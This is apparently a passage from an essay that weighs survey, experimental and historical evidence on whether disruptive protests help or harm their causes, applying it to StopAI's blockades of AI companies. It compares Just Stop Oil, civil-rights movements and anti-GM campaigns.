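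Protests look more damaging when people are asked how protests affect them. For *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, Patterson and Mann surveyed 1,031 American adults for the University of Pennsylvania in October 2022, shortly after activists threw soup at a Van Gogh painting. 46% said protests that stopped traffic or damaged art lowered their support for efforts to address climate change, 40% said they had no effect and 13% said they raised it. In a small experiment within the survey, half the respondents answered the question about protests before being asked whether fossil fuels endanger public health, and half answered it afterwards. The order made no significant difference to their beliefs about fossil fuels.

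The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because one concerns support for action and the other a belief about health. A brief reminder is also a weak test, because people had just seen the soup protest on the news. But the 46% figure is poor evidence of harm, since respondents had to guess what they would think if the protests had never happened. Many probably used the question to express dislike of the protesters. Among Republicans, 69% reported a loss of support, but many of them can't have had much support to begin with.

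In a second survey, Patterson and Mann described the activists to some people as "pretending to damage" art instead of damaging it. Disapproval was about the same either way. This suggests that people would disapprove of StopAI chaining a closed office about as much as an open one.

### A blockade or no story at all

James Ozden, who founded Social Change Lab, objects to the design of the activist's dilemma experiments (*Feinberg et al., 2020*) because every participant reads about a protest, whereas in real life a march gets little coverage and a blockade gets a lot. This objection is fair if the aim is attention, but if each story about a blockade lowers support, more coverage does more harm.

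Clara Vandeweerdt, a political scientist at the University of Copenhagen, compared people who read a news article about a disruptive protest with people who read nothing. The articles covered a motorway blockade in Denmark and an interrupted snooker match in Britain. According to the University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025), readers were 10 to 19 percent more likely to name climate change as a major issue. Their general concern about it did not change, but they became less favorable to the protesters' specific demands. For example, people who read about activists blocking a road to stop new motorways liked new motorways more.

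A larger British trial had results more favorable to activists. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* (Vandeweerdt) reports preliminary results from 2,573 people who each read one of 100 real news articles about disruptive protests, and 649 who read none. Reading an article raised the share who named the environment among the country's top problems by 13 percentage points, from 13%. Support for three environmental policies rose by 3 points from 47%, but the share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5 points from 54%. Concern about climate change again did not change.

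The British and French results conflict on policy, and nothing in the two designs clearly explains why. One advantage of the British trial is that it used real articles, chosen partly by how many people were likely to read them. The Danish result suggests that a blockade may reduce support for the specific demand people associate with it, but not for broader policies. For StopAI, that would mean less support for banning superintelligence but perhaps no loss of support for safety testing.

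### Which kinds of harm the experiments found

The table sorts the results by the four things StopAI could discredit. "Concern" means belief that the problem is serious, and "policy" includes the protesters' own demands.

| What could suffer | Studies finding harm | Studies finding no clear change | Studies finding a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The protesters' reputation | Feinberg and colleagues; *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*; Simpson and colleagues; Joly and colleagues; Nylund and colleagues | None | None |
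| Concern | Social Change Lab (short term) | Patterson and Mann; both Vandeweerdt studies | Nylund and colleagues |
| Policy | Feinberg and colleagues (the cause, in five of six experiments); *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*; Vandeweerdt's motorway study | Joly and colleagues; Simpson and colleagues | Vandeweerdt's British trial |
| Moderate groups | None | *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*; Joly and colleagues | Simpson and colleagues |

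The critics are plainly right that civil disobedience hurts the protesters' own reputation. Their claim that it reduces support for policy is reasonable but disputed, and their claim that it reduces concern about AI risk is weaker. None of these experiments found that radicals reduced overall support for a moderate group, which is the harm PauseAI US has worked hardest to avoid.

Most of these studies measured opinion minutes after a single reading. Nobody knows whether the small effects add up over dozens of articles or disappear by the next morning. Many of the groups were invented, so participants had no history with them, whereas StopAI is a real group whose co-founder went missing after an alleged threat. Support also depends on who is protesting. De Kleer, De Vries and van Teutem (2025), in *Public Support for Pro-environment and Environment-Critical Movements*, showed 2,528 Dutch people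 the same protest actions by either climate activists or farmers, and people supported the farmers more.

Answering a survey also costs nothing. Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026), in *Do Words Matter?*, instead let 1,907 people in Britain earn up to £2 and give part of it to a climate charity after reading about a protest. People gave slightly less after a negative report than after a neutral one, but the difference could be due to chance. An exploratory analysis linked radical tactics to lower giving only indirectly, through readers' judgments that the tactics were unacceptable or ineffective.

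The closest experiments on AI test messages rather than tactics. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test on 1,063 people in which risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Social Change Lab wrote in a funding proposal on Manifund that "virtually no empirical research exists" on how to mobilise people around AI governance, and its planned experiments also compare messages. StopAI's talk of extinction might therefore fail to mobilise people even at a lawful march. To separate the effect of the message from that of the blockade, researchers would have to vary the two independently, as Simpson and his colleagues did with goals and tactics.

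## What studies of real campaigns show, and whether they apply to StopAI

Too few people know StopAI for a poll to detect its effect, but nearly everyone in Britain came to know Just Stop Oil. That group started in 2022 with one demand, that the government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Its members blocked oil depots and a motorway, threw soup at a Van Gogh painting and interrupted tennis at Wimbledon.

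### Just Stop Oil in the polls

Social Change Lab commissioned three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each around the group's first campaign, in spring 2022. They took place on March 29, before the protests, on April 9, in the middle of them, and on April 19, after most of them. By then 63% of respondents had heard of the protests. Only 18% supported them, and 56% opposed them.

Support for the group's goals did not fall. Respondents rated three policies, including an end to new oil and gas licences, without hearing whose goals these were. The average rating went from 4.61 to 4.67 out of 7, a change that could be chance. Concern about climate change did not measurably change either. The surveys were large enough that the margin of error allows for a drop in support for the goals of at most about 0.03 standard deviations, which is tiny. Opinion could still have fallen in one part of the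 population and risen in another.

The protests may also have made people more willing to act, but the evidence is weak. The share who said they were likely to take part in some form of climate activism rose from 8.7% to 11.3%. Taken alone, the underlying result had a p-value of 0.02, meaning that a change at least that large would turn up 2% of the time if nothing had really changed. But the researchers tested several outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely, and correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.09, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. People were not significantly more willing to volunteer, donate or break the law. A major UN climate report also came out between the first two surveys, which could have affected people's answers.

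A backlash might take longer than three weeks to appear. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) covers the group's campaign until it ended its disruptive protests in March 2025. Concern about climate change stayed high throughout, though only 16% of the public had a favorable view of Just Stop Oil.

Opinion did turn against the group's demand for a while. In May 2023 more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed it. By July more opposed it, though by February 2025 supporters were ahead again. During the shift against the ban, ministers were using the group to attack their rivals, and one called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Berglund and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the protests caused this shift. Most of it came from Conservative voters, whose own government was arguing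 that new licences would make Britain less dependent on Russia. And when the researchers asked 250 people what Just Stop Oil wanted, only 17 gave a reasonably accurate answer, and people can hardly reject a policy out of dislike for a group if they don't know the group wants it.

Just Stop Oil's record on attention is better. In April 2023, a climate march in London drew at least a hundred times as many people as the group's largest protest, yet the group's small disruptions that month got more coverage. This supports James Ozden's complaint that experiments ignore how little press a march gets. Newspaper articles mentioning oil and gas licences also rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a jump in coverage of the group. But reporters gradually paid less attention to what the protesters wanted. In April 2022, 19 of the 27 Guardian articles that mentioned Just Stop Oil clearly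 stated its demand, compared with two of 34 in June 2023.

StopAI cites Just Stop Oil as proof that a small group can win. Britain's Labour government adopted a ban on new oil and gas licences, and Just Stop Oil claimed victory. But Labour had already backed the ban in opposition, and Berglund and colleagues think it impossible to say whether any party would have acted differently without the protests. They judge the group "neither effective nor counterproductive" on public opinion. They are less sure about its effect on the right to protest, because the Conservative government cited Just Stop Oil to justify tougher laws against disruptive protest, which also apply to lawful groups.

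### Did the radicals help Friends of the Earth?

The best-known field evidence for a positive radical flank effect comes from a later Just Stop Oil campaign. In November 2022, its activists spent a week climbing gantries over the M25, the motorway around London. YouGov surveyed 1,415 people for Social Change Lab just before the blockade and again just after. Ostarek and colleagues published the study in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024.

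The researchers compared changes in each person's answers. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to increase their support for Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate environmental group. For each one-point increase in awareness, support rose by 0.09 points, a link that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007).

Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) instead emphasises the rise in the share of people supporting Friends of the Earth's goals, from 50.4% to 53.7%, equivalent to about two million people. The fund, which finances disruptive groups, presents this as evidence of a flank effect. But the UN climate summit COP27 opened the day before the blockade began, and Social Change Lab accepted that the summit could explain the overall rise. The study's averages suggest Just Stop Oil accounts for only part of the rise. Awareness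 of the group rose by 0.21 points and support for Friends of the Earth by 0.06. At 0.09 points of support per point of awareness, the extra awareness would explain about 0.02 of that 0.06, or a third.

The protesters may not have caused even that third. Social Change Lab later wrote in Big Issue that awareness of a protest "made people more likely" to support Friends of the Earth, but nobody had randomly assigned people to hear about it. Comparing people with their earlier selves rules out lasting differences between them, such as age or party, but some people may have followed the news more closely that fortnight and so heard more about Just Stop Oil, the summit and Friends of the Earth. The researchers reply that awareness of Just Stop Oil should then also have gone with more support for climate policies, and it did not. This is a reasonable argument, though reading about an organisation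 could make someone like it without changing their mind about policy. The survey also asked about both groups together, which may have increased the contrast between them.

However, people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were no more willing to sign a petition for Friends of the Earth, give it money or attend its events.

A German study suggests that such gains may also be brief. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) examined how coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, affected attitudes to the more moderate Fridays for Future. The researchers used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments. In the month after heavier coverage of the blockades, news articles became more favorable to Fridays for Future than its own protests would predict. Reader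 comments did too in left-leaning outlets, but they became more hostile in right-leaning ones. The researchers did not find these patterns over longer periods.

### The civil-rights precedents

Supporters of disruption also appeal to history. Waging Nonviolence (2022) describes the flank effect as "fairly well demonstrated" in past movements, citing the sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term. In a 1984 article and a later book, Haines traced between 1952 and 1970 the outside donations to seven American civil-rights organisations, from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. Donations to the moderates generally grew from 1957, while donations to the most radical groups fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had driven white donors toward the moderates instead of turning them against the whole movement.

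Haines's income data were poor. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, pointed out that 46% of the figures were estimated or missing. Haines also left the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims out of the income analysis, though he gave them much of the credit for making moderates acceptable. Donors may also have given more for other reasons, such as the movement's victories.

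Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) has much stronger evidence, which concerns votes. He compared counties near a protest with similar counties that were not. Nonviolent Black-led protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote nearby by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points, while violent protests lowered it. To check that the violence itself was responsible, Wasow used rainfall in the week after the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968. Rain keeps people indoors and is unrelated to politics, so it approximates a random assignment of riots. Among mostly white counties, those where dry weather made riots more likely moved toward the Republicans that November. Rain earlier or later in the month, when there were few riots, had no such effect. In about 75% of Wasow's simulations of the 1968 election without those riots, the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon.

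Protests seem to have affected public opinion through news coverage. Newspapers ran front-page stories about civil rights during waves of nonviolent protest and about riots during violent ones, and the public's main worries changed accordingly. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963.

This is encouraging for StopAI, since the nonviolent protests included sit-ins that broke the law. But they worked best when police or mobs attacked the protesters, whereas the San Francisco police wrote StopAI's protesters citations and cut a chain. The jailing of Wynd Kaufmyn at 69 is the closest StopAI has come to winning the kind of sympathy those attacks produced. Ryan Enos, a political scientist who has studied the effects of riots, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial politics today differ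 greatly from those of the 1960s and that lessons from that decade should be applied with caution. Applying them to protests that aren't about race requires even more caution.

### Armed groups and forgotten failures

Sam Kirchner's alleged threat means StopAI also faces questions about violence, which are separate from those about blockades. Chenoweth and Schock (2017), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, examined 106 nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government or win independence. The success rate was 46% when an armed group was fighting at the same time and 60% when there was none. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that violence helps peaceful campaigners.

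Campaigns that ran alongside an armed group also had about half as many participants as those that didn't, roughly 50,000 compared with 100,000 in countries of similar population. Violence may frighten people away, or militants may take up arms where few people turn out. These figures don't apply to StopAI, because one expelled activist who allegedly made threats is not comparable to a guerrilla army. The concern about recruitment might still apply, since a parent who would join a lawful march may stay away from a cause that news reports connect with a lockdown.

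Chenoweth and Schock also criticise the wider research on flanks for relying on single movements, usually American ones. Studies that compare many cases have found that moderate groups benefit little from having more militant ones alongside them. William Gamson, for instance, studied a random sample of 53 American protest groups from 1800 to 1945 and found that moderate groups did no better when more militant ones pursued the same interests.

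Single cases mislead partly because people remember the movements that won. Activists cite the civil-rights movement because it succeeded, and few people write about small groups that blocked a door and gave up. The same bias hides the damage radicals can do, since a cause they ruined early would leave few traces for historians.

Failed peaceful campaigns can go unrecorded more easily than failed armed revolts, which cause deaths and make headlines. In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) measured how much these gaps could affect the field's most famous finding, by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. One critic had found 13 South American campaigns missing from the data. Eleven of them were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. In Dworschak's simulations, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign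 was enough, on average, to overturn the finding. This doesn't show that nonviolence fails, but it is a reason for StopAI to be less confident that 3.5% of the population can force a change, a hope it takes from Chenoweth's research on the same kind of historical record.

### Would StopAI have the same effects?

The most obvious difference is how well known the groups are. By the end of the M25 campaign, 92% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, which also began as a small group. Any effect it had on Friends of the Earth came through people who knew about it. StopAI doesn't have such an audience yet, so the studies of Just Stop Oil indicate what might happen if StopAI became famous.

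Small numbers alone need not prevent StopAI from succeeding. In the late 1990s, European campaigners against genetically modified crops won a halt to new approvals without marches of tens of thousands. Some of them, dressed as superheroes, took over the headquarters of Monsanto, the leading seed company. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to the crops rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France. The campaigners were also lucky, because mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had just made Europeans uneasy about what scientists and farmers were doing to animals and food. Shoppers could also put pressure on supermarkets, which removed the products, but there is no similar intermediary between OpenAI and its users.

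The protests against genetically modified crops also show that a campaign can succeed without expert agreement. The protesters won even though the scientific consensus is that the crops are safe, which is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants AI policy to follow the evidence. Their success weakens a common objection to AI protest. One critic of PauseAI calls it premature to imitate the climate movement, because scientists agree about climate change and disagree about AI. The critic compares blockading an AI company over extinction to staging an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-19th century, and says passers-by will see only a caricature of a doomsayer. The argument fits StopAI better, since PauseAI doesn't blockade offices. Expert agreement surely helps, because a skeptical onlooker who looks up climate change finds scientists backing the protesters.

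A positive flank effect also requires people to know which group is which. Social Change Lab suggested that it may work best in large movements, where the line between radicals and moderates is clear. Friends of the Earth had been a household name for decades before Just Stop Oil existed. Most Americans have never heard of PauseAI US or ControlAI, and the names "StopAI" and "PauseAI" are similar enough that some reporters have mixed them up. Moderates can make the difference clearer by publicly distancing themselves from radicals. Chenoweth and Schock describe research finding that moderates in the Texas women's movement gained influence with politicians this way. PauseAI US has publicly distanced itself from StopAI, but few people noticed.

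StopAI chose a better target than Just Stop Oil did on the M25. Social Change Lab found a sign of greater willingness to act after the blockades of oil depots but none after the motorway blockade, and speculated that the public saw disrupting the oil industry as more legitimate than disrupting drivers. Blocking OpenAI's entrance is more like blocking a depot, because it disrupts the company StopAI opposes. The comparison is loose, because the two campaigns differed in many other ways, and in Nylund's experiment the choice of target made no difference. The civil-rights sit-ins were more closely tied to their cause than StopAI's protests are, because people who sat down at a segregated lunch counter were breaking the rule they opposed, while StopAI doesn't object to trespass law.

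The strongest reason to think StopAI could hurt its cause more than Just Stop Oil did is that AI risk is unfamiliar. The British public had heard about climate change for decades and was already worried, so a few weeks of protest could do little to change its mind. Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest that such familiarity explains why experiments find more harm than field studies do. People in experiments usually encounter an invented group for the first time and react with annoyance, while the public in a field study has had time to get used to the protesters. Most people who read about StopAI are as new to the group as the participants in an experiment. The experiments may therefore be the better guide to StopAI's first effects, and the Just Stop Oil polls may be the better guide to its effects after years of coverage.

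European campaigners against genetically modified crops had Green parties in several national governments. AI protesters had nothing similar in 2023, and this looked like their greatest weakness. But in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligence, which Reason covered in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law, and its introduction is no evidence that blockades helped, since lawful groups were campaigning at the same time. Opponents could now try to embarrass its sponsors by calling them the political wing of StopAI, much as British ministers did with Labour and Just Stop Oil. Labour still won power and kept its policy, though its cause was far more popular than a ban on superintelligence may prove to be.
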